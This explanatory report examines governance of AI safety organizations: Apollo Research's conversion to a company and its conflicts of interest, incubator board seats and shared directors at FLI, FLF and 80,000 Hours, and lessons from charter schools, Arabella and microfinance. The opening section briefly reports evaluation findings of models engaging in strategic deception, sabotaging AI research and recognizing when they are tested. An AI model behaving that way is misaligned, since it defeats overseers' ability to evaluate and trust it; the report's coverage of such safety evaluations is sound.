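An evaluator that earns money from AI companies may be tempted to test their models less rigorously. Apollo already had this problem as a nonprofit, because it charged the companies it evaluated. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the conversion, rules out payment that depends on results and investment from organizations whose models Apollo evaluates. The rules don't mention software sales, so as written they would let Apollo evaluate a company's models while selling that company a monitoring product.

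Apollo's published record shows no obvious softening so far since it became a PBC. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models from August 2024 to July 2026. Eight of the ten before the conversion were of OpenAI's models, as were four of the six after it, so Apollo already relied on one company before it converted. Before converting, Apollo reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Since then, it has reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested) Apollo had seen. It also declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

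Six assessments are too few to prove much, and the models differ. Commercial pressure could also affect which questions Apollo asks, and that wouldn't show up in a list of answers.

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made evaluations the company's "second priority", behind research into how scheming arises. It argued that tests of current models can't predict what the next generation will do. That reason is scientific, and a shift toward basic research is the opposite of what one would expect from a company chasing sales. At the same time, Apollo was building Watcher, a product that blocks or records bad behavior by coding agents. By December, Apollo reported on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher was processing trillions of tokens (small units of text) a month for business customers. The same page carries praise from two OpenAI leaders, which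 is awkward because Apollo evaluates OpenAI's models.

The hardest test so far began in November 2026. Under *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and check whether models try to undermine human control. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses.

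Mowshowitz considered Apollo a credible choice but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo evidently had doubts too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published that September, had warned that such evaluations might be of little value if evaluators lacked the necessary access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that outside researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

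Apollo accepted the limits but complained about them in public, which a thoroughly dependent contractor would avoid. Its legal form doesn't obviously explain the limits, because OpenAI also decides how much METR and Transluce can see, and both are nonprofits. Both agreed to assessments at OpenAI that month. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, shorter than Apollo's.

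Being a company matters more if someone wants to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, another of the four groups in the program, and that Goodfire refused. OpenAI could not buy METR this way, because METR is a charity and has no shares to sell. Apollo has shareholders, and a large enough offer would give them a strong reason to sell to a company whose models Apollo evaluates.

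## Board seats kept by incubators and directors shared between organizations

Charities such as METR cannot be bought, but another organization can still control a charity through its board. After a spinout, a host or incubator may keep the legal power to choose the new organization's directors, or it may share a director with the new organization without keeping any power over it. The two arrangements look the same in a website's list of board members.

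### Forms of control, from sole membership to a shared director

A sole member has the most power because it elects the board and can usually remove it. This lets it control almost any decision, even if the governing document gives it no other rights. In a UK charitable company, a sole member can alone dismiss directors and rewrite most of the articles. EV UK was the sole member of EV US until December 2022, so in principle it could have replaced the whole American board.

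An incubator that appoints most of the directors has nearly as much power from day to day. But its appointees owe their loyalty to the new charity, and the incubator can't lawfully tell them how to vote. If they defy the incubator, it has to wait for their terms to end or, if the governing document allows, replace them.

An incubator with a minority of the board seats needs other directors' votes to pass anything, but it can still see the accounts and argue its case before the board decides. It may also be able to block a merger or closure, because many governing documents require more than a simple majority for these decisions. If closing a charity takes two-thirds of a five-person board, four directors must agree, so any two can prevent it.

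An observer attends board meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote. Observers generally don't owe the charity a director's duty of loyalty, and the board can ask them to leave while it discusses their employer. An adviser has no right to attend meetings.

A director who happens to sit on both boards is the weakest tie between a founding organization and its spinout. Such a director has a full vote, which an observer lacks, but the founding organization has no right to the seat and can't send a replacement when the director leaves.

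| What the founding body has | Budget | Chief executive | Merger or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole membership | Can replace the directors who set it, and often reserves approval | Can replace the directors who choose, and sometimes appoints directly | Usually votes on both |
| Right to appoint a majority | Appointees can pass or reject it | Appointees can hire or dismiss | Appointees can approve, unless the rules require a larger majority |
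| Minority of seats | Needs other directors' votes | Needs other directors' votes | Can block if the required majority is high enough |
| Observer | Can comment | Can comment | Can comment |
| Adviser | Can comment if asked | Can comment if asked | Can comment if asked |
| Shared director, no right to the seat | No power of its own; the director has one vote | No power of its own; the director has one vote | No power of its own; the director has one vote |

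The table covers only legal power, not the influence that comes with funding.

### How two seats out of five can become a majority

Suppose an incubator fills two of five seats and the board decides by a majority of those present. When everyone attends, a motion needs three votes, so the incubator's two directors need one more, and the other three can outvote them only by voting together.

Two directors who vote together hold a strong position on a five-member board. If each of the other three voted at random, the pair would win 87.5% of the time (1 − (1/2)³). One director acting alone among four random voters would win about 69% of the time (11/16). Real directors don't vote at random, and most board votes are probably unanimous, but two people still gain a good deal by voting together.

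Absences give the incubator's two directors more power. Many boards set their quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, at a majority of the directors, which here means three of five. If the incubator's pair attends with only one other director, they can pass a motion by themselves, two votes to one. If each director independently attends 80% of meetings, the chance that the pair and exactly one other person attend is 0.8² × 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or about 6%. For a board that meets monthly, this would happen about once every 16 months, and more often if someone chose the dates with this in mind. At another 25% of meetings, the pair would face two others and could block any motion by tying the vote.

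Resignations are more serious than absences. If two of the other three directors resign, the incubator's pair becomes a majority of the remaining board. If the board chooses its own members, the pair can then pick both replacements, which can make that majority last.

Raising the quorum to four solves the problem of the three-person meeting, but it would let the incubator's two directors block any meeting by staying away. It is probably better to require three votes for major decisions, however many directors attend, and to let only the other directors fill vacancies among their own seats.

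All of this assumes that the incubator's two directors vote together. Two employees with the same manager and the same briefing will often reach the same answer without instructions.

### One director with two duties of loyalty

Two organizations have a board interlock when they share at least one board member. The shared director owes a full duty of loyalty to each organization. This usually causes no difficulty, because two AI safety charities can both do well, but sometimes what helps one harms the other.

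If two organizations that share a director both apply for a foundation's $500,000 grant for research on AI evaluations, the director may have seen both draft budgets and know which team is about to lose its best researcher. Using that knowledge to help one organization would betray the other's confidence, but withholding it may mean failing the first. A director who recuses themselves won't vote on either application but will still have the confidential information.

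When a new organization buys payroll and accounting from its former host, a director who sits on both boards must seek a low price for the buyer and a price that covers costs for the seller. On a $100,000-a-year contract, a 10% change in price moves $10,000 a year from one charity to the other, and the director can't act in the interests of both when negotiating it.

A shared director can face a conflict of interest when the new organization's researchers conclude that a policy its founding body advocates would make AI less safe. Publishing that conclusion serves the new charity's purpose but may embarrass the founding body. If the director suggests a few more weeks of review, colleagues may be unable to tell whether this is ordinary care or an attempt to protect the founding body, and the director may not be sure either.

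Conflicts of interest are hardest for outsiders to detect when they keep an organization from publishing criticism because, unlike a grant application or a contract, an unwritten report leaves no record.

### The Future of Life organizations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns for AI regulation and funds research. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told Filan (2025) that the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), an incubator, was FLI's "sister organization". He said FLF had a staff of two and gave new organizations seed funding and operational support in their early days.

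In 2022 FLF and FLI had almost the same board. FLF's first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, a website that compiles nonprofit filings, lists Aguirre, Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Mihaela Chita-Tegmark as the four voting directors. All four were also FLI directors that year, along with Viktoriya Krakovna, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The same five people appear in FLI's 2014 return and on its current board page, *Our people*. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married.

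In 2022, FLF reported on its return that it had no members, that no one else could elect its directors, and that its board's decisions needed no outside approval. All of its directors came from FLI's board, but the return doesn't show that FLI appointed them. The founders may have made themselves directors of both organizations.

Tax law seems to have encouraged some of this overlap. A third body, the Lightcone Foundation (unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong), had the same four directors in 2022. Its return, also reproduced by Siviq, lists it as a Type II supporting organization of FLF. A supporting organization avoids the rules for private foundations through its close relationship with a public charity. Type II requires the same people to control or manage both, so the shared directors helped the foundation qualify.

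FLI's accounts also classify it as a supporting organization, though they don't give the type. Its mission statement, as quoted in Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, begins "to support the Future of Life Foundation", an incubator that is younger and less well known than FLI.

A lot of money moves within this group. Lightcone received $162.6 million from related organizations in 2022. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* record a $45.2 million grant from Lightcone in 2025, about 99% of FLI's revenue. At the end of that year, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for salaries and other costs that FLI had paid on its behalf under a cost-sharing agreement. FLI owed FLF $430,343 in consulting fees.

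With boards like those of 2022, recusal could not have resolved a dispute over such a bill. If every director who sat on both boards had withdrawn, only Krakovna would have been left to decide for FLI, and nobody for FLF. The accounts show no sign of such a dispute, and organizations with the same mission and leaders have little reason to overcharge each other. But a donor can't rely on their boards as independent checks on one another. For 2022, at least, it is more realistic to treat FLI, FLF and Lightcone as one group with three legal entities.

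FLI's accounts for 2025 show that Aguirre was still a director of FLF and Lightcone, but not whether those boards had otherwise changed. They also list him as a board member of Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors, and the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic effects of AI.

### What FLF keeps in the organizations it launches

In February 2025 Aguirre said that FLF had "sort of fully launched one thing", CARMA. The charity Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs sponsors CARMA, according to CARMA's *about us* page. A sponsored project doesn't have a board of directors, so FLF can't hold a board seat at CARMA.

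CARMA has several ties to the Future of Life organizations. Its founder and leader, Richard Mallah, joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 and still works there part-time as its principal AI safety strategist, according to CARMA's *our team* page. The same page lists Aguirre at the end, next to people who seem to be CARMA's advisers. FLI also gave CARMA money for general support in 2025.

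Mallah's job is probably a closer tie than Aguirre's advice. FLI advocates mandatory licensing for the most advanced AI systems and a pause on developing artificial general intelligence. CARMA studies AI policy, so its researchers could find that a licensing scheme FLI favors would do little good. If they published that finding, Mallah would be leading the organization that criticized FLI's position while working on FLI's strategy. CARMA's public record contains no sign that this has happened, and Mallah's years at FLI are also a reason FLF would have trusted him with a new organization.

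Wise Ancestors, which works to prevent animal extinctions and preserve species' genetic data, is the closest example of a retained board seat. FLI funded it first, and FLF later took it over. Aguirre sits on its board, but FLI's accounts, which list the directorship, don't show how he got it. FLF may have a right to fill the seat, Wise Ancestors may have asked him to join, or he may be there because he cares about the subject. Unless FLF has a right to name his successor, its link to the board could end when he leaves.

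### 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures

When 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures (EV) in 2025, it recruited nearly all its directors from organizations it already knew. The list below comes from 80,000 Hours.

| Person | Board | Main position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Alex Lawsen | Company | Open Philanthropy; formerly 80,000 Hours |
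| Joshua Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR |
| Anna Weldon | Company and charity | Chief operating officer of CEA; former EV board member |
| Susan Shi | Charity | General counsel of EV, about to join CEA |
| Katie Hearsum | Charity | Chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy |

The list shows only one board interlock, which Weldon creates between the company and the charity. The other ties are mostly through employment. Lawsen worked for Open Philanthropy and Hearsum for Longview, but neither is listed as a director there. Counting only shared directors would miss these employment ties, which may matter more because an employee of a funder or sister organization has a salary to lose, while someone who sits on two boards has no boss at either.

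The charity's board deserves closer scrutiny than the company's because the charity owns the name and the content. Once Shi moved to CEA, two of the charity's three trustees would work there. CEA also tries to get people into high-impact work, so it could compete with 80,000 Hours for donors. If Weldon recused herself from a decision about money for the company because she sits on its board, the motion would pass only if Shi and Hearsum both supported it.

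None of this shows that CEA, Open Philanthropy or Longview had a right to appoint anyone, and 80,000 Hours mentioned no such right when it announced the names. A simpler explanation is that the new charity had to take over contracts, money and intellectual property from EV, and few candidates would have known how EV worked, as Weldon and Shi did.

EV's own ties to FTX were similar. Nick Beckstead was an EV trustee and chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an EV trustee and an adviser to the foundation. Their loyalties could conflict over any grant from the foundation to EV, whether or not either sat on the foundation's board.

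After FTX collapsed, both trustees recused themselves from all EV discussions about it. An organization that shares leaders with its largest donor loses their help when the donor gets into trouble. Dealing with the collapse was EV's main work for months, and the boards were holding hour-long meetings twice a week. Some board members eventually left, partly because their recusals prevented them from contributing much.

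As far as the Mintz investigators could tell, EV also did not learn of the fraud through the connection, though one might expect a charity whose trustee runs the donor's foundation to know more about the donor than other charities do.

### Measuring how connected a group of boards is

Interlock density is the fraction of pairs of organizations that share a director. With n organizations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six organizations have 15. If four of those pairs share a director, the density is 4/15, or about 27%.

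One person who sits on many boards can raise this figure a great deal. Aguirre sits on the boards of FLI and seven other organizations. These eight organizations form 28 pairs, and he is a shared director in every pair, so the density is 100%. If he left every board but FLI's, the only remaining links would be those created by other shared directors.

The density also depends on which organizations are counted, so a figure such as 30% would mean little without a list of them. Adding the two 80,000 Hours entities and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, gives 11 organizations and 55 possible pairs. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, an undated speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists Tallinn on the center's board. At least 30 links are known: Aguirre's 28, Weldon's one, and Tallinn's one between FLI and the Center for AI Safety. The density falls to about 55%, though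 nobody has left or joined a board.

Density also counts a link the same whether two boards share one director out of five or four out of five. It helps to report the share of directors in common as well. For FLI and FLF in 2022, that share was 80%, or four of the five people who sat on either board.

### Building a map from public records

Nobody appears to have published a map of board interlocks among AI safety organizations, although most of the data is free. In the US, the data comes from Form 990. ProPublica publishes the returns, offers an API for its database, and links to IRS files that contain directors' names in machine-readable form.

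The work would go roughly like this:

1. List the organizations and their employer identification numbers, and fix the list before looking for links.
2. Extract everyone whom each return marks as a director or trustee.
3. Match the names across organizations and check each match by hand.
4. Record each director's dates of service, where available, and keep only the links that overlap in time.
5. Look separately for evidence of appointment rights.

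The second step is easy to get wrong. ProPublica's list for FLI includes employees titled "Director of Operations" and "Director of Communications", whom a search for "director" would wrongly count as board members. The form has a separate box for board members, which the map should use instead.

Shared directors are also hard to identify because their names vary between records. Krakovna appears as Viktoriya, Viktoryia and Victoria, and Chita-Tegmark as both Mihaela and Meia. FLF's 2022 return lists Aguirre twice because he held two offices, so counting entries rather than people would give FLF five directors instead of four.

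Tax returns sometimes contain conflicting information about the same people. For 2022, FLF reported that all four of its directors were independent and that none had received pay from a related organization. Lightcone had the same four directors that year but reported only one as independent. It also reported that FLI had paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. Under the form's rules, a director generally isn't independent if a related organization employs them, and FLF had listed FLI as related, so FLF's first return looks mistaken on this point. Comparing returns can help catch such errors when mapping ties between organizations.

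The answers in Part VI of the form about members, the election of directors and outside approval help identify appointment rights. Schedule R lists related organizations, and Schedule A shows whether a charity is a supporting organization and, if so, which type. A US charity must also provide its application for tax exemption on request, and the application normally includes the original bylaws.

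British records are better for tracing board ties. Companies House lists when each director joined and left, and their month and year of birth, which helps distinguish people with the same name. It also publishes companies' articles, where a founding body's right to appoint directors would normally appear, and a register of anyone who can appoint or remove a majority of the board. Charitable incorporated organisations (CIOs) aren't listed there, so tracing their board ties requires the Charity Commission's register of trustees.

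Some organizations would still be missing from the map. US groups with income under $50,000 normally file only a short electronic notice, which ProPublica leaves out. Sponsored projects file nothing under their own names, so CARMA would be missing despite its several ties to FLI unless the researcher added it by hand. Returns also appear long after the year they describe, so the map would always be somewhat out of date.

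### Whether shared directors help or harm

Research on other nonprofits offers only a little guidance. In 2005, Chao Guo and Muhittin Acar published a survey of 95 urban charities that asked, among other things, about their board links and how they worked with other organizations. Charities with more board links to other nonprofits were more likely to have formal collaborations, such as joint programs, than informal ones such as sharing information. This fits the idea that shared directors build trust. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because two charities that already work closely together may decide to exchange directors. The survey also measured cooperation, which says little about how willing linked charities are to criticize each other. (Cases where the founding body held actual control are a separate matter, and other fields have more evidence on them.)

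The practical argument for sharing directors is that good ones are hard to find. The job is usually unpaid, and UK charities find it very difficult to pay their trustees. Directors also need some technical knowledge to judge whether a research agenda is sensible or results are too dangerous to publish. EV US spent a long time looking for a new chief executive and found nobody with enough knowledge of both operations and the effective altruism community. A rule against shared directors might leave young organizations with worse boards, or with boards made up of the founder's friends.

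Shared directors also bring knowledge of the host to the spun-out organization. Someone who served on the host's board knows what it promised donors and why a contract has a strange clause. If the two organizations disagree over a bill, a person both sides trust can often settle it with a phone call.

However, organizations are partly responsible for the scarcity of directors, because a board of five doesn't need five experts on AI risk. One or two can judge the research, while an accountant, an employment lawyer or someone who has run a hospital department can supervise the rest of the organization's work. EV came to a similar view after FTX collapsed. It had favored philosophy and familiarity with effective altruism when choosing directors, and it began to put more weight on operational experience.

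The main argument against overlapping boards is that the same people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two charities are each deciding whether to accept money from a dishonest donor, and each has five directors who independently have a 60% chance of seeing the problem. A board refuses the money if at least three directors see the problem, which happens about 68% of the time. With two separate boards, the chance that both accept the money is 0.32², or about 10%. If the same five people sit on both boards and judge the donor once, the chance is 32%.

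The average number of mistakes is the same whether two charities share a board or have separate ones, but with a shared board both charities make them at once. This is bad for a field with few organizations, because with separate boards, the charity that refused the money could have hired the other's staff or taken over its work.

Directors who serve both charities might also have better judgment, since they see more of the field. If this raised each director's chance of seeing the problem from 60% to 70%, the shared board would accept the money only 16% of the time, roughly halving the average number of mistakes. Both charities would still fail together more often than if they had separate, less well-informed boards (16% against 10%). Whether sharing directors is better overall depends on how much harm it does when both fail at once, which seems very bad in the case of a large donor's fraud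 but hardly matters for an ordinary hiring decision.

Muted criticism is harder to measure. AI safety groups depend on one another's frank opinions about research, and a shared director gives both groups a reason to raise complaints privately first. Private criticism can work well, and often gets a faster correction than a public argument. But outsiders, including funders who might have acted on the problem, then never learn about it.

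An incubator can keep most of the benefits of board representation with limited power. It could take one seat for the first two years, when its knowledge is most useful, and then move to an observer role that the board can end. The governing document should specify who fills the seat and when the incubator's right to it expires. Without an expiry date, the new organization would have to ask the incubator to give up the seat, possibly while also asking it for money.

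## Evidence from other sectors where the founding body kept control

Few AI safety organizations have left a host that kept seats on their boards, so no one can yet measure the effect of those seats. Other sectors have far more cases. Organizations that start charter schools often help choose the schools' boards and then sell the schools services. Lending charities have turned their lending operations into banks and kept shares in them. Large companies have spun off divisions and kept their own directors on the new companies' boards.

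Charter schools and managed charities show how conflicts of interest arise. Microfinance researchers have argued about mission drift for thirty years. The best measurements of how a new organization performs when its parent keeps some control come from research on companies. Most of these studies compare organizations that also differ in other ways, so they usually can't establish that the founding body's control caused the result.

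### Charter schools and their managers

A charter school is a publicly funded American school run by its own board under a contract with a public body called an authorizer. Minnesota passed the first charter school law in 1991, and teachers, parents and other local people opened most of the early schools. Management organizations, which run schools for a fee, soon joined them. In the 2010–11 school year, these organizations served about 1,900 of the country's 5,700 charter schools, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Assessment of Charter and Education Management Organizations* (2016). About two-thirds of the organizations were nonprofits.

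For this audit, the inspector general's staff reviewed 33 managed schools in six states, mainly from July 2011 to March 2013. They found 36 weaknesses at 22 of the schools. These were conflicts of interest, deals between related parties, and cases where the manager handled steps of a transaction that the school should have checked.

The auditors warn that this two-thirds rate can't be projected to other charter schools, since they chose schools partly from news stories and earlier audit findings about the schools' managers. They also had no comparison group of charter schools without managers, so the audit can't establish whether managed schools have more problems than the rest. The audit is most useful for its details of how the problems arose.

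Some of the financial weaknesses began with the choice of the board. At six of the 17 schools with such weaknesses, the manager had appointed some or all of the board, or board members also sat on the manager's board. At one Pennsylvania school, the manager's president and chief financial officer both sat on the school's board and signed the management contract for both sides. An official of a Texas school sat on the boards of both the school and its manager, did legal work for the school, and failed to recuse himself from the vote on his pay for that work.

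A manager can also control a school through the school's bank account. At 13 of the 33 schools, the board gave the manager substantial authority over spending. One organization ran three schools in Michigan and one in New York under contracts that required them to hand over all their federal, state and local funding. It paid the bills without the boards' approval and kept whatever was left each year as its fee, so it earned more by spending less on the schools. A Pennsylvania school paid $485,000 over six years for services from a vendor that its manager owned, also without the board's approval. In the worst case, the chief executive of another Pennsylvania manager wrote himself checks for about $11 million from a school's accounts in a single school year.

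Leasing a building from the manager made it harder for a school to leave. Nine schools leased theirs from the manager or one of its affiliates. One in Florida ended its management contract in January 2013, then lost its lease with the same organization as of June 2015 and was at risk of closing because it had nowhere to move. Another Florida school, which had the same board as its manager, decided to expand its building, extend the lease and pay the manager more rent. Because they shared a board, nobody independent of the manager represented the school in that deal, although the decision may have been sensible for a growing school.

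None of the state rules that the auditors describe prevented a charter school's manager from picking the school's directors. At the time, the charter school laws of Michigan and California had no conflict-of-interest rules. Florida required board members to disclose their financial interests, and schools to disclose which employees were related to school leaders. New York schools needed a code of ethics that covered disclosure. In Texas, an official with a substantial interest in a business had to file an affidavit before voting on it. Pennsylvania went further and barred a school's administrators from taking pay from a company that served another charter school. Some conflict rules may cover only the school's officials, not the manager's.

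The Education Department had not treated managed schools as a special risk, because it thought they were much like its other grantees. After the audit, it agreed that some managers might add to the risk and proposed a group of senior officials to study the problem.

A founding body can be good at the work and still write a contract that unfairly favors itself. The audit covered control of money and compliance with federal programs, so it doesn't show that managed schools teach badly. An experienced manager can spare a new school many mistakes, and some nonprofit networks, such as KIPP, have good academic records.

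A research charity may rent desks from its former host, use the host's payroll service and run its experiments on the host's computing account. If one contract covers all three, a board that wants to change its payroll service must also find a new office and a new computing provider. The Florida case suggests putting each service in a separate contract and giving the new organization the right to keep its office for some months after it ends the other contracts.

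### Arabella Advisors and New Venture Fund

Arabella Advisors was a for-profit firm that did much of the daily work of several large charities. Eric Kessler, a former Clinton administration official, started it in 2005. New Venture Fund, a fiscal sponsor with more than 100 projects, began in 2006 and became Arabella's most important client. Kessler sat on the fund's board for some years. The fund reports revenue of close to $800 million in one year in its *Recent Report Highlights the Growth and Value of Fiscal Sponsorship*.

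New Venture Fund paid Arabella to do much of the work of running the charity, which most charities leave to their own employees. The fund's board therefore depended on Arabella, whether or not Arabella had any right to appoint directors. A board in this position can vote to change suppliers, but would then have to replace a large part of its operations.

By 2023 Arabella was a $60 million business with 425 employees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025). It did most of its work through New Venture Fund. If its revenue was divided the same way as its work, the fund was paying it more than $30 million a year, which would have been roughly 4% of the fund's revenue. That doesn't look excessive, since sponsors commonly charge their projects 5% to 12%, but the comparison is rough because the fund had other operating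 costs. But in 2023 critics questioned $228 million in fees that Arabella had received, a sum that must cover several years.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the price was fair when the seller's founder helps govern the buyer. Kessler gave up his executive and management roles at Arabella and sold most of the business in 2020, which removed much of the problem. But others had also worked on both sides, including Lee Bodner, New Venture Fund's president in 2025, who had been a managing director at Arabella.

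Arabella's clients gave mostly to progressive causes, and House Republicans held hearings about the firm and introduced bills to make political money more transparent. The attorney general of the District of Columbia investigated allegations that Arabella had broken nonprofit tax law and concluded in 2024 that they were unfounded. That finding is strong evidence against the legal accusation, but a lawful arrangement can still leave a charity's board with little bargaining power.

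Despite the legal result, Arabella announced in November 2025 that it was closing. That June, the Gates Foundation had ended a 16-year relationship in which Arabella administered $450 million of the foundation's money. Some nonprofits that had worked with Arabella then distanced themselves from it to protect their own relationships with Gates. Sunflower Services, a new public benefit corporation, bought the part of the business that serves fiscal sponsors and took on about 243 of Arabella's staff. New Venture Fund was the lead investor, and two other clients, the Hopewell and Windward funds, also invested.

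The charities now own the company that serves them. If Sunflower overcharges New Venture Fund, part of the extra profit belongs to the fund, so the company's owners have less reason to want high prices. Bodner told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that nonprofit ownership would keep the company in line with the charities' missions, and denied that the Gates decision had prompted the change. But the people are largely the same. Sunflower's chief executive came from Arabella, and its board chair had chaired New Venture Fund.

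The buyers did not disclose the price. New Venture Fund could hardly have done without the staff who ran its operations, and that dependence would have weakened its bargaining position. But Arabella had just lost a very prominent client and had its own reasons to sell, so it isn't obvious which side had the stronger one.

Arabella's management didn't keep projects from leaving, since New Venture Fund says dozens of its former projects now operate independently. Arabella's reputational trouble is probably more relevant to AI safety groups. Once outsiders saw the firm and its clients as a single network, criticism of one affected the others, and an official finding in Arabella's favor did not undo this. A think tank that advises legislators on AI could have the same trouble if its incubator also lobbies and the two share directors, even if the incubator plays no part in its research.

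### Microfinance charities that became banks

Microfinance lenders, most of them charities, make very small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks don't serve. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM moved its lending into a new bank, BancoSol, in which it held shares, and many others have converted since. They usually convert to raise money from commercial investors and to gain the right to take savings deposits, which most countries reserve for regulated institutions. Apollo Research gave a similar reason for its conversion, that a nonprofit could not grow fast enough.

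The best-known case is the Mexican microfinance bank Compartamos, whose shareholders sold about $450 million of stock when it went public in 2007. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microfinance, had warned that better-off clients crowd poorer ones out of any lending program. The Compartamos sale convinced many people that profit had become the goal. The charity that founded Compartamos was one of its large shareholders, so it stood to gain from a high share price. A founding charity with a valuable stake in a company has a financial reason to approve of its profits and can't be counted on to restrain the company.

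Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, looked for drift across the whole industry, using rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was the average loan, the total value of a lender's loans divided by its number of borrowers. The idea is that poor people borrow small amounts, so a rising average suggests that a lender is moving toward richer clients.

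They found no drift in the industry as a whole. Adjusted for differences in purchasing power, the average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Lending to groups and in rural areas, which tends to reach poorer people, became more common. The only change that suggested drift was that fewer lenders reported a preference for lending to women.

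Changes in the sample may explain part of this result. Lenders that make small loans may have joined the ratings late, as Mersland and Strøm acknowledge, which would lower the average loan size even if every existing lender were drifting. The lenders may also not be typical, because all of them had agreed to be rated, mainly to attract outside funding.

Mersland and Strøm also found that lenders with higher profit per borrower made larger loans, as Yunus would have expected. But so did lenders with higher costs per borrower, and cost mattered more. A small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one, so an inefficient lender can hardly afford to make small loans. The lenders were not assigned their costs at random, so these estimates depend on how well the study's statistical methods account for the ways costs, profits and loan sizes affect one another.

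The study does not show what happens when a charity becomes a company, and it calls for research on that. Mersland later worked on such a study, *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016), which followed 66 lenders before and after they converted from charities to shareholder-owned firms. Comparing each lender with its own past is better than comparing charities with banks, which may have differed from the start.

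Borrowers got cheaper loans. Lenders' income from interest and fees fell from 39.5% to 33.6% of the value of their loans. D'Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 points of that fall to conversion and the rest to an existing trend. Running costs fell by almost 10 points, but the researchers attribute only about 1.1 points of that to conversion. Donations and subsidized loans shrank as commercial funding grew.

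Average loans more than doubled, from $566 to $1,368, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. D'Espallier and colleagues conclude that mission drift "cannot be ruled out." Mersland and Strøm's flat industry average is compatible with this, because most lenders had not converted and an average can hide changes at a minority of lenders.

An older study by Women's World Banking, a network that supports lenders to low-income women, gives more reason to worry. Frank's *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift* tracked 27 lenders, most of which had converted, from 2002 to 2006 and compared them with similar lenders that had not. Women's share of the converted lenders' clients fell significantly after conversion. The lenders reported their own figures, and the sample was too small for statistical tests to show clearly whether conversion caused the fall.

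None of these studies separates lenders whose founding charity kept shares or board seats from those whose charity gave them up. D'Espallier and colleagues count both as conversions. The microfinance studies therefore offer evidence about becoming a company, but hardly any about whether keeping the founding charity on the board prevents mission drift.

Frank warns that conversion nearly always brings in new capital, and that founders can then lose control to the new shareholders. Women's World Banking planned an investment fund that would buy shares in several of its member lenders and use the board seats to keep them focused on low-income women. It evidently thought board seats were a useful enough defense against mission drift to spend money on them. Unlike a founder that simply retains a seat, the network would have had its own money at risk as an investor.

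### The dispute over average loan size

When a lender's average loan grows, at least three things could have happened. Suppose it starts with 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $200 each.

- It keeps all 1,000, and half of them repay reliably and move up to loans of $600.
- It keeps all 1,000 at $200 and adds 200 better-off clients who borrow $1,400 each, using the profit on them to support the small loans.
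- It drops 250 of the poor borrowers and replaces them with better-off clients who borrow $1,000 each.

The average loan rises to $400 in every case, but only in the last has the lender left poor people behind.

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, make this argument with a formal model. They count a larger average loan as drift only if the lender is crowding out poor clients, and they think the usual data can't distinguish this from using richer clients to pay for poorer ones. A lender in a region with few very poor people will also run out of such clients sooner, and may seem to have abandoned its mission when it has served most of those it could reach.

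Their examples show that average loan size alone is weak evidence of mission drift. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity whose stated mission is to reduce poverty, and almost the same, $199, at Spandana, an Indian company that aimed to be a leading provider of financial services. The average at Compartamos, a Mexican lender often cited as a case of drift, was $450, but we would expect part of that gap because Mexico is much richer than Bangladesh.

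CGAP, a research and policy group that works on financial services for poor people, had raised the question a decade earlier in *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001). Frank quotes its figures for Latin America, where loans averaged $803 at regulated lenders and $322 at unregulated charities. CGAP asked whether this was drift or the natural result of clients' businesses growing. Its later article, *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?*, explains that a client's first loans are small mainly because the lender is testing whether they will repay. The article says it is "a serious mistake" to treat a larger average as proof of drift.

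These critics are right that a rising average loan size doesn't prove drift. A flat average doesn't rule it out either, because a lender could drop its poorest clients while lending less to everyone else. Mersland and Strøm suggest better measures, such as the percentage of clients below a poverty line or the average loan to new customers. Either would be harder to collect than loan totals, which every lender already has.

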